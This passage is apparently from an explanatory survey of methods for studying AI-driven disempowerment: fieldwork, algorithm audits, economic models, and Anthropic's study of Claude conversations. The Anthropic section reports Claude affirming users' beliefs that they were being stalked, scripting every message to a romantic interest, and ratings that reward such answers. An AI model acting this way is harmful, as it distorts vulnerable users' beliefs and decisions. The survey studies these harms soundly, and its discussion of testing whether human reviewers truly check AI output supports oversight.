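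Another explanation is that the tax office and the courts together kept the rule in place. This requires that the law left room for something milder, since otherwise the law alone would explain the outcome. The State Advocate's 2009 advice indicates that it did, so the explanation passes this hoop test. There is also evidence close to a smoking gun. In late 2012, officials advised state secretary Frans Weekers against reclaiming every year's allowance from parents in a case called De Appelbloesem. He wanted to be more lenient still and ask only for the parents' unpaid contributions. On 19 December, the Council of State upheld full recovery. His officials then told him that no other legal option remained, and he gave way. They had just argued for leniency, which makes it less likely that they were using the ruling as a pretext for being harsh.

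Senior officials seem to have known that they were catching innocent people. In 2015 they put the "dilemma" of the 80/20 approach, and its effect on the 20%, on a list of points to raise with politicians, which they would have had little reason to do if they had thought every parent was a fraudster. A memo from February 2016 proposed labelling anyone who owed more than €3,000 as malicious or grossly negligent, without any verification, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans. The committee could not establish what came of the memo, so it is evidence only that someone proposed this shortcut.

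Both tests depend on the records. The committee complained that ministries supplied information late or incompletely and had substandard systems for keeping it, so a document may be missing only because someone lost it.

### Employees as supervisors

The committees in the Dutch case began after the harm had happened, but fieldwork can also start while a change is under way. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) discusses the gradual disempowerment argument alongside an MIT study in which employees moved into supervisory roles, and rightly calls the workplace evidence narrower.

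The original is in Armstrong and Shah's *Humans in the Loop* (2026). Between 2023 and 2025, their team did dozens of interviews at more than 20 companies in health care, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. They also met representatives of more than 50 organisations. They promised anonymity to anyone who wanted it, and let the organisations they named comment on the findings but not edit them. Google's Digital Future Initiative and the Siegel Family Endowment paid for the work.

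People who used generative AI at these companies did less of a task themselves and spent more time checking the AI's output. At the hospital network Mass General Brigham, software drafted replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit. An insurer wanted its field agents to review information gathered by an AI system instead of searching the manuals themselves. Companies generally automated tasks or small groups of tasks and did not aim to replace whole jobs. The researchers found no consistent effect on the skills employees needed.

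The interviewees were often managers rather than the workers whose jobs had changed. Armstrong and Shah acknowledge this and compared the interviews with a large survey of workers from late 2023, treating a manager's account as more credible where the two agreed. Most of the companies were large, established leaders in their industries, and many were eager to take part. Some examples describe what a company hoped a tool would do. The study is good evidence that supervision is spreading in firms like these, but it doesn't show how common the change is in the whole economy.

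It also leaves open whether the supervisors review what the AI system drafts or only sign it. A manager may not know, and a researcher would have to sit beside an employee to find out.

Two of the most useful findings were unplanned, and no productivity statistic would have included them. A large retailer gave shop staff a chatbot for questions about stock and products, and staff also used it to ask about their insecurities at work and tensions in their teams. A financial firm was worried that its teams collaborated less as they used more generative AI, perhaps because people no longer had to ask one another for help.

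### What fieldwork misses and what it catches early

The Dutch parliament held two inquiries into the childcare allowance because it had gone wrong. Studying only disasters makes it easy to blame features that harmless organisations also have. Plenty of benefit offices may have strict rules, savings targets and risk models without ruining anyone. Researchers usually address this problem by comparing the disaster with a similar case that turned out better. The tax office administered three other benefits, and officials applied the label of malice or gross negligence mostly to childcare allowance, where the sums were higher, which suggests that the amount at stake mattered. The comparison is imperfect because the government later found institutional bias in the other benefits too.

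A single case also can't show how common a harm is. The 94% figure covers labels inside one tax office, so it can't be used to estimate how many risk models elsewhere end in scandal. To estimate that, researchers need counts across many organisations or users, such as large-scale data on AI conversations.

The Dutch committee had trouble getting information even though it could demand documents and question witnesses under oath. University researchers depend on consent, which organisations with something to hide are probably the least likely to give. Published workplace studies may therefore describe better-run organisations than average, unlike published scandals, which describe worse ones.

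Fieldwork is slow as well. The MIT team began in 2023 and published in April 2026, so much of their material is about the chatbots and drafting tools that companies tried first. Their main finding may hold for later AI agents, but someone would have to go back and check.

The most serious limit follows from Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Fieldworkers can only observe institutions that still depend on people. Journalists, MPs, an ombudsman and eventually judges ended the Dutch scandal, but the case cannot show whether they would have succeeded if AI systems had written the files and answered the parliamentary questions. It also gives some reason to doubt how well human staff protect the public even now. Several senior tax officials told the committee that the all-or-nothing rule had made them uneasy, but what they sent to ministers shows very little of that unease. A modeller who assumes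 that officials restrain the state would have to account for this.

Defenders of fieldwork reply that it finds signs of harm before statistics do. The Dutch case supports them. Regular progress reports on childcare allowance contained totals, targets and performance indicators, but did not show the families' distress. A memo in late 2019 showed that the office had turned down about two-thirds of requests for personal payment plans because of supposed malice or gross negligence, in many cases without a second assessor. An observer in the office might have noticed years earlier that second assessors were not always used.

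The equivalent in an office that uses AI would be an official who clicks "approve" every few seconds without reading, and whose approvals appear in the statistics as human oversight. In an August 2026 position paper that EconoTimes describes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that repeated requests to approve an AI agent's actions may make people pay less attention, and that long automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. Their argument still needs to be tested by measurement. Road safety offers a precedent. Oduro and Kneese cite investigations of two autonomous vehicle crashes in which the cars had suitable safety functions, but the human operators rarely used them or did so hesitantly. Anyone who reviewed only the design would have counted the safeguard as present.

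Fast approvals are as ambiguous as low override rates, but Armstrong and Shah suggest that employers can help resolve the ambiguity by planting random errors and seeing whether the reviewers catch them. A fieldworker who suspects that reviewers aren't reading what they approve could ask an organisation to do this, then report the share of errors caught alongside their own observations.

### Why there is so little of it

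In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in AI safety and ethics why AI safety researchers do not do more fieldwork. They surveyed 93 people and interviewed 17 of them, recruiting mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Of those surveyed, 32 worked mainly on technical questions, 26 on sociotechnical ones, 25 on governance and 10 on normative questions. They defined "human research" as any direct collection of data from people, which includes surveys and laboratory experiments as well as ethnography.

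Participants rated how often they used various methods and how much they would like to. In every discipline, they wanted to do more human research than they did, and they wanted field studies more than laboratory ones. They also rated how useful different methods would be against four risks, including skill erosion and human extinction. Sociotechnical researchers rated human methods 0.74 points above alternatives such as automated benchmarks. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.33 points smaller for future risks, which are the subject of most of the gradual disempowerment argument. However, one technical researcher who was interviewed wanted evidence from people in the form of a collection of indicators that correspond to human disempowerment.

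The biggest obstacles were practical. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated lack of time at 2.6, lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a roughly $300,000 study of people working with AI. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. A third said that field studies depend on partnerships and might take ten times as long for a smaller sample. Junior researchers also met resistance from their supervisors, and one planned to include the human questions in a doctorate that would still look like ordinary AI research.

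Some interviewees doubted the quality of human research, criticising experiments with poor controls and studies that measured "trust in AI" badly. Others pointed out that companies update their models too often for human studies to keep up. Technical researchers tended to be unfamiliar with qualitative work, and one thought its evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers.

The sample probably overstates the field's support for human research. Bo and colleagues recruited through one conference and their own networks, and people who dislike such research had less reason to volunteer, especially for an interview. More than 90% of the participants were in North America or Europe, and few worked in industry. Bo and colleagues, who all do human research, want funders to allow for its higher costs. They do not want human research to become compulsory, because researchers without the training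 might add a few participants for show, a practice they call "human-washing".

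## Running audits and measuring use at scale

Fieldwork can show how a harm happens, but not how often. To measure that, researchers have to examine many decisions or conversations, using the same method for each. In an audit, they compare a deployed system's outputs or decisions with a stated standard.

### An audit, step by step

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nurses and appointments, and they rely on commercial algorithms to find those patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is a well-known audit of one of the most widely used.

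An audit needs a standard of fairness, and Obermeyer and colleagues based theirs on the programme's purpose. They required that patients with the same risk score be about equally sick on average, whatever their race. In symbols, E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White], where H is a patient's health, R is the score and E means the average. As the COMPAS dispute showed, a system may satisfy one definition of fairness and fail another. Auditors should therefore choose a definition before they see the results, because otherwise they can make almost any system pass by picking a definition it satisfies.

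The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All the patients had insurance, so the audit cannot show how the algorithm would treat people without it.

How much an auditor can explain depends on their access to the system. Outsiders can often only send it test cases and compare the answers, which may reveal a disparity but not its cause. By contrast, Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores, its input data, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records.

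They then compared Black and White patients with the same score. The hospital automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair to be swapped were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

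The last step is to estimate the error. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in chronic conditions less than once in a thousand times. Many patients appeared in the data for more than one year, and three records of one person provide less information than records of three people. The researchers therefore grouped the records by patient when they calculated the margins of error. They also checked that the programme itself had not improved patients' health enough to distort the comparison. These statistics do not cover every error. If Black patients saw doctors less often, for example, some of their illnesses may never have been recorded, and the true gap would be larger.

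### How the choice of what to predict caused the bias

The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 per Black patient and $4,995 per White patient, so a developer who audited the algorithm against cost would have passed it.

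But cost is a poor measure of need when some people get less care than others. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on likely reasons, including barriers such as transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how sick Black patients were. This is a failure of construct validity, because the score measured spending instead of the need the hospital wanted to measure.

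The researchers tested this explanation by training new algorithms on the same patients and changing only what each algorithm predicted. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7% Black when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Predicting flare-ups was somewhat less accurate for identifying high spending, as the highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. The researchers also worked with the algorithm's developer on a version that predicted a mix of costs and flare-ups, which reduced the disparity by more than 80%.

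Doctors made the final decision on enrolling many patients, but they did little to correct the racial disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### Harm between systems

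The algorithm predicted costs and the hospital enrolled people with high scores, so in one sense nothing had malfunctioned. The harm came from using cost predictions to decide whom to enroll. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they audited the algorithm against the hospital's purpose rather than the developer's target.

Some harms arise across several systems, so an audit of any one system will not find them. Suppose three employers each use software to screen job applicants, and each program wrongly rejects 10% of the qualified ones. If the programs make unrelated mistakes, all three will reject about one qualified applicant in 1,000. If the employers use the same program and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, all three will reject one in ten. An auditor who examined each employer separately would find a 10% error rate each time and could not tell whether the mistakes were shared.

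To find the difference, the auditor would have to follow the same applicants across employers, which requires the employers to share records. Audits of single systems also miss changes in applicants' behaviour. Applicants may learn to write for the software or stop applying.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls a system's immediate outputs its first-order effects and the longer-term consequences of using it second-order effects. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, measure only first-order effects. Most use fixed questions and score each answer separately, so they leave out how people interpret an answer and act on it. The paper recommends testing systems in ordinary use, with the people affected, and using programme evaluation, which assesses whether an intervention achieved its purpose in practice. It is a position paper and does not show that these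 methods would catch a harm spread over several organisations.

### What Anthropic measured in 1.5 million conversations

AI companies can observe how people use their products at a scale no fieldworker can match. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wrote *Who's in Charge?* with two outside academics, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had previously co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

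The study counts people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead them about which other roles would suit them, or lead them to put salary above the creative work they care about. It might also draft a cover letter that misrepresents their motives, and they might send it. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no more disempowered under this definition.

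A transcript seldom shows what people truly value or what they do next, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls the prescriptions and knows more than the patient. The potential is always there, but whether it leads to harm depends on how the doctor behaves.

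The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each conversation's potential for three kinds of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as the user's regret. Software then grouped and summarised similar conversations, so the researchers did not read individual users' chats.

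| Potential for | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

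Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Potential was also more common when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority.

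In some of the severe cases, Claude told users they were right about being watched or stalked, and treated technical glitches as proof. In others, it wrote every message a user sent to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and said how many hours to wait before replying. Users usually asked for this kind of help. Some later regretted sending what Claude had written.

To look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these for longer. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise came soon after the release of two new models but continued for several months, so the release is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people who leave ratings may also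 have changed. For instance, as models improved, fewer users may have complained about simple failures, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the sample.

Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or relied on a judgement that wasn't theirs. They stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because those users did not know the beliefs were false. A company that trained its models to please users in the moment could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

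### How far the Anthropic figures can be trusted

With 1.5 million conversations, chance has little effect on the rates, but misclassification could have a much larger one. The researchers compared Opus's ratings with those of a human labeller on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. The ratings matched 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. But the headline figures depend on the boundary between moderate and severe, which are only one level apart.

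Opus rated roughly 1,100 conversations as having severe reality distortion potential. Wrongly rating 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe would produce about that many, and a check of 50 conversations cannot rule out a 1% error rate. In a separate test, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, so the study also missed some cases. The rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

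These rates are also per conversation, not per person. The researchers could not link one person's chats, so they could not track growing dependence over several months. They also had no comparison showing how users would have fared without Claude. For example, one group of users let Claude's tarot readings guide decisions about love and work, but some of them might otherwise have gone to a human fortune-teller and done no better.

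Within these limits, the study is good evidence that some people hand over judgements to a chatbot and that some come to regret it. It shows very little about institutions. A ministry could replace half its staff with AI while every remaining official held accurate beliefs and acted on their own values. *Who's in Charge?* itself says that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. Low rates of severe cases are therefore about as likely if Kulveit and colleagues are right as if they are wrong.

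Using the conversation as the unit of analysis also hides harm to people outside it. In about 50 conversations, users asked for complete news articles, mostly on military and political subjects, that would evade AI detectors. The researchers classed this as a moderate risk to the users, who had delegated their writing. They did not study how the articles affected readers.

Anthropic held the data, set the definitions and used its own models to judge its own product. The results are unflattering, which makes it less likely that the company deliberately softened them. The researchers published their prompts so that other companies can run the same test, but outsiders still cannot check the original conversations. Obermeyer and colleagues avoided relying on the developer by getting their data from a hospital that used the algorithm. This approach may also be useful to auditors of other systems.

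### When a search finds nothing

Audits can easily miss rare harms. Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 random cases and finds no harm. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, each case would have a 99.9% chance of being harmless, so the chance of finding no harm in all 3,000 would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. At higher rates, the chance would be even lower. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. Over a billion uses, that rate would still mean a million harmful cases.

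If an audit finds no harmful cases, dividing three by the number of cases checked gives an approximate upper limit on the rate of harm, at 95% confidence. The true rate may be zero, but an auditor would need three million cases without harm to lower that limit to one in a million.

An audit's upper limit on the rate of harm is an average over everyone in the sample. If a group makes up 1% of users, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 30 of them, and finding no harm among those 30 is still consistent with a rate of about 10% in that group. An auditor who suspects that a harm affects a small group should sample that group separately.

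The calculation assumes that the auditor would recognise the harm. If she notices only half the cases, the ceiling doubles. In the Anthropic study, the researchers found no sign in 1.5 million conversations that users had taken on value judgements that weren't their own. The shortcut would put the rate below 1 in 500,000, but the result is very weak evidence that this harm is rare, because the researchers had found no real example to test this part of the classifier on while developing it, and a user who has lost sight of their own values is unlikely to say so.

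### Incident databases and public complaints

Another way to find rare harms is to wait for people to report them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes two large collections of such reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses language models to gather incidents from international news and has catalogued more than 17,000. The AI Incident Database has more than 1,600 reports, which people submit from news and other sources.

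*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC. Most of them harmed people who had not been using the AI system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. Malicious use contributed to 198, more than any other cause. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most of them harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI.

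It could also come partly from what gets reported. Deepfakes are sensational and easy to understand, so journalists probably cover them more than other harms. Employees who use AI against the rules hide it, and companies have little reason to publish problems they find during testing. Li and colleagues acknowledge these biases. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been hurt, they assumed someone had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, Li and colleagues treated the decision as a mistake.

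Incident counts are not adjusted for how much AI systems are used. If reports double in a year, the systems may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or reporters may have become more interested.

For system-level harm, the definition of an incident is a bigger problem than reporting bias. Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition also requires it to be sudden. A gradual loss of critical thinking, or of influence over a government, does not happen on a particular date, so more complete reporting would not add it to either database.

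Complaints on social media depend less on events. Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and kept 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI, including people's fears. They found growing concern about AI agents that expose private data, employers who introduce AI too early, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. Some of these concerns may appear on Reddit before they reach the news.

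Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and some posts are themselves AI-generated. The filter also made mistakes. The researchers checked 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had rejected. Their accuracy figures imply that 15 of the kept posts were not about AI harm and that one of the rejected posts was. With around five million posts left out, a miss rate of one in 50 could mean 100,000 missed complaints.

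### Indicators of disempowerment

People who worry about gradual disempowerment want leading indicators, which change before the harm appears. The easiest to collect are adoption figures, such as the share of code that AI writes. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, argues that such figures don't distinguish empowering uses from disempowering ones. A programmer who has AI write all her code may be getting more of what she wants, or may no longer understand what she is releasing. Employment and wage data have a related weakness, because they show whether people are paid but not whether they are in control.

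The post suggests several other indicators and recommends interpreting adoption figures alongside interviews. All of them need some further evidence:

| Indicator | How it can mislead | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | It rises with helpful and harmful use alike | Interviews with the people doing the work |
| How well people can predict what a system will do | They may foresee a result that they cannot change | A test of whether they can get a different result |
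| Whether people say they feel disempowered | Someone with false beliefs may feel well informed | A comparison with facts they could not see |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | The organisation may ignore what they catch | A record of what happened after each catch |

Formal measures of power, which count how many outcomes someone could bring about, have a similar problem. In the post's example, an AI hands you a remote control for the universe without telling you what the buttons do. You could in principle cause almost anything, but you would not be very empowered.

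Planting errors, which Armstrong and Shah also recommend, is the most direct way to test whether human reviewers really check the work they approve. Suppose officials at a benefits office approve decisions drafted by an AI system. An auditor inserts 50 drafts with known mistakes among several thousand genuine ones, and the officials catch 40. Their catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error from about 67% to 89%. If they caught only five, their approvals would be close to a formality, no matter how many the office reported as human oversight.

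The result depends on how the auditor designs the test. The planted mistakes have to resemble those the system makes, and the officials must not know which drafts contain them. The officials should face their normal workload, because someone with ten seconds per case will miss mistakes they would notice in ten minutes. The auditor also needs to count how many correct drafts the officials reject, since an official who rejected everything would catch every planted mistake. Someone also has to remove any planted mistakes that get through before they affect a real claimant.

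A reply to the forum post argues that such tests focus on failures that are easy to anticipate and leave out institutional incentives. Reviewers may spot an error and say nothing because they fear liability, or they may report it and wait months for a response. Senior officials at the Dutch tax office, for example, already knew that their approach caught innocent parents, so testing whether they could recognise one would have missed the problem.

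An auditor can partly answer this objection by recording, for each planted error the reviewer catches, who was told, how long the correction took and whether anyone changed the system. But correcting a planted error costs an organisation almost nothing, so a test with invented claimants would not have reproduced the pressure on the Dutch tax office to recoup the cost of its extra checks.

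## Building and testing economic models

Audits and usage records cover AI systems that people already use, but the gradual disempowerment argument is mostly about a future economy in which AI does nearly all work more cheaply than people. Economists study such an economy by writing their assumptions as equations and working out what follows.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to use computers to do every kind of valuable work. He concludes that people would still earn wages but that labour's share of income would fall towards zero. His model bears on the second link of the disempowerment chain, the movement of income away from labour.

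### Restrepo's model, step by step

The model divides the economy into kinds of work, such as nursing or repairing power lines. People can do each kind, computers can do it, or they can share it. The amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the work people do, Q is the computing power that firms assign to it, and α is how much computing power it takes to do one unit of human work. If α is 5, ten units of computing power do as much as two people. If nobody knows how to do the work by computer, α is infinite and only people can do it.

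All this work together produces the economy's output. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output. He also assumes that every α eventually becomes finite, which is his definition of AGI, and that total computing power grows without limit. He accepts that a therapist's empathy may be hard to replace, but thinks enough computing power could make up for its absence, so he gives such work a high but finite α.

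Work with a finite α can be automated, but whether that is worthwhile depends partly on whether the work is a bottleneck. The economy cannot keep growing unless people or computers do ever more bottleneck work, or the value of that work rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include energy, logistics, science and national security. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, without that work becoming extremely expensive. He suggests that hospitality, the arts, customer support and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

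In the model, computers eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work. Suppose only people repaired power lines. Their number is fixed while the rest of the economy grows, so each extra repair becomes more valuable. At some point a repair is worth more than the computing power needed to do it, and firms start to automate. People may still repair lines alongside the machines. Some supplementary work never becomes valuable enough to automate, so only people do it.

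Wages then depend on the cost of computing power. If replacing a worker takes 5 units of computing power and each unit could earn $10 elsewhere, she earns $50. An employer who had to pay her more would use computers instead, and one who paid her less would lose her to a competitor. People whose supplementary work is not worth automating earn less than it would cost to replace them.

When all work is a bottleneck, Restrepo's equation for output becomes

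Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is now the economy's total computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all workers, and A is the output from one unit. Labour share is H/(Q + H). H has a ceiling and Q does not, so labour share tends to zero.

### A small example

Suppose all human work is worth 1 unit of computing power, and each unit produces 1 unit of output. If there is also 1 unit of computing power, output is 2 and workers receive half of it. If computing power grows to 99 units, output is 100 and workers receive 1%. Their total wages are 1 in both cases, so they gain nothing from the fifty-fold increase in output.

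Restrepo cites rough estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in 2023, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Computing power would have had to grow at least 80,000-fold to match the brains of 8 billion people, the point at which labour share in the example is 50%. AI may need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job, which would bring that point closer.

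*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) misreports the total computing power of all human brains as 10^18. If that figure were right, the world's computers would already have a thousand times as much computing power as humanity.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could leave, produce things the old way and earn more. The proof covers only total wages, so some workers could still lose a great deal.

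### Changing one assumption at a time

A proof like Restrepo's shows that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. It is not evidence that AGI will arrive or that computing power will keep growing. Anyone who accepts all of Restrepo's assumptions has to accept that labour's share of income vanishes, so a sceptic has to reject at least one. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which ones matter. Economists can also use a model to check whether a written scenario is internally consistent, as they did with the 2026 Citrini scenario.

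Suppose AI could do only half of the essential work and people had to do the rest. A simple equation for this is Y = 2√(Q × H), with the same starting output and wages as in the first example.

| Computing power | Output if AI can do everything | Total wages | Labour share | Output if half the work needs people | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
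| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 99 | 100 | 1 | 1% | about 20 | about 10 | 50% |

The economy grows much less when it still requires human labour, but workers end up about ten times better off. The finding that labour's share of income vanishes therefore depends on the assumption that AI can do every bottleneck task.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) questioned this assumption and several others in *Discussion*, their conference response to Restrepo's work. They give the example of athletes, whom computers cannot replace because people pay to watch humans struggle. But they add that unlimited growth may not require AI to do everything. If the economy can grow without more human sport, and nobody pays ever higher prices for it, athletes will not stop labour's share of income from falling.

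Computing power may also stop growing. In the first example, labour share would settle at 10% if computing power stopped at 9. Thompson and colleagues report that annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Better algorithms can compensate. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. But automation can be possible long before it is cheap. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that for some visual tasks it would make sense to employ people for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

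Restrepo himself changes another assumption by letting AI do scientific research, which improves technology and so raises the output of people as well as computers. Suppose computing power grows by 10% a year and, in his equation for how ideas get harder to find, the difficulty parameter is 2. Technology then improves by 5% a year and output grows by 15%. His equations imply that wages also grow by 5% a year, while labour share still tends to zero. The conclusion that wages stay flat is therefore less robust than the conclusion that labour share vanishes.

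Land, energy and minerals matter more for whether people end up poor. The model's main version has no scarce resources apart from labour and computing power. If AI companies can outbid people for land, wages may fall, and Restrepo concedes that his proof about total wages then no longer holds. He expects AI to help increase the supply of these resources, and argues that wages and rents together would still rise, but a worker who owns no land could still end up poorer. Kulveit and colleagues' absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, requires something like AI companies outbidding people for scarce resources.

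Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain even without such shortages. They note that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas today's economy is already partly automated, and that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They also warn that the owners of AI companies could use their wealth to gain overwhelming political power and pay workers less than they contribute. Restrepo's model leaves out politics, so it cannot be used to test whether people who lose income also lose influence.

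### A model with firms in it

Restrepo's economy is so simple that it makes no difference whether work happens in one giant firm or a million small ones. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents a model in which the organization of work does matter. It distinguishes competence (how well a worker does a task) from coordination (how well workers combine their efforts). A team of people with different strengths can outperform AI that beats each of them on average, because copies of one AI model share the same weaknesses.

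One example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm's weaker skill holds it back, so coders who work only with other coders earn 1.49 each, while coders and writers who work together earn 4.13. The coordinators are poor at both tasks but make larger teams workable, and they earn 2.41.

Imas and colleagues then add AI that is about as competent and cooperative as the average person and costs 1 unit per copy. Nobody loses a job, but wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 for coders and writers and from 2.41 to 1.30 for coordinators, because AI firms expand supply, which lowers the price of what people produce.

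AI firms stay small if AI becomes more competent without coordinating better. But if its coordination passes a certain threshold, each extra copy makes the others more productive, and a single AI firm can take over almost an entire large market. Earlier models that divide the economy into tasks, like those Restrepo builds on, are a special case in which a firm's size doesn't affect its productivity.

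The two models also give different reasons why people might lose work suddenly. In Restrepo's, firms automate gradually when computing power is scarce, which gives workers time to move to other work. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, they automate each task as soon as an algorithm can do it. A worker's pay then drops abruptly when AI learns the last task that only people with her skills could do.

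In Imas and colleagues' model, how suddenly AI replaces workers depends on whether people and AI work in the same firms. In one calculation, a mixed firm gradually replaces its coders and writers as AI becomes more competent. In another, people work in separate firms, and all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once when AI firms become cheaper. To illustrate these job losses, Imas and colleagues raised the income people could get outside the firms from 0.25 to 1. With a lower outside income, people might have stayed and accepted lower pay, so the result depends partly on the value they chose.

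Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and Imas and colleagues wrote their paper at Google DeepMind. Anyone can check their mathematics, so any bias is more likely to be in the assumptions.

### Payroll records and young workers

Current data can show whether the economy has started to move in the direction the two models describe, though neither describes the present economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could do their tasks.

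They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81).

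The gap came from firms hiring fewer young workers, so it does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Someone a software company did not hire may be working elsewhere. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites an earlier version of the study as evidence that unemployment rose by 16% in these roles, but the study measured a relative fall in employment.

Before any adjustment, young workers' employment had grown by about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. AI is only one possible cause of this gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several others by comparing the two groups.

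| Rival explanation | How they tested it | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates rose in 2022 | Adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates | 18 points |
| Technology companies had hired too many people | Left out technology firms, then computer occupations | Similar or slightly smaller |
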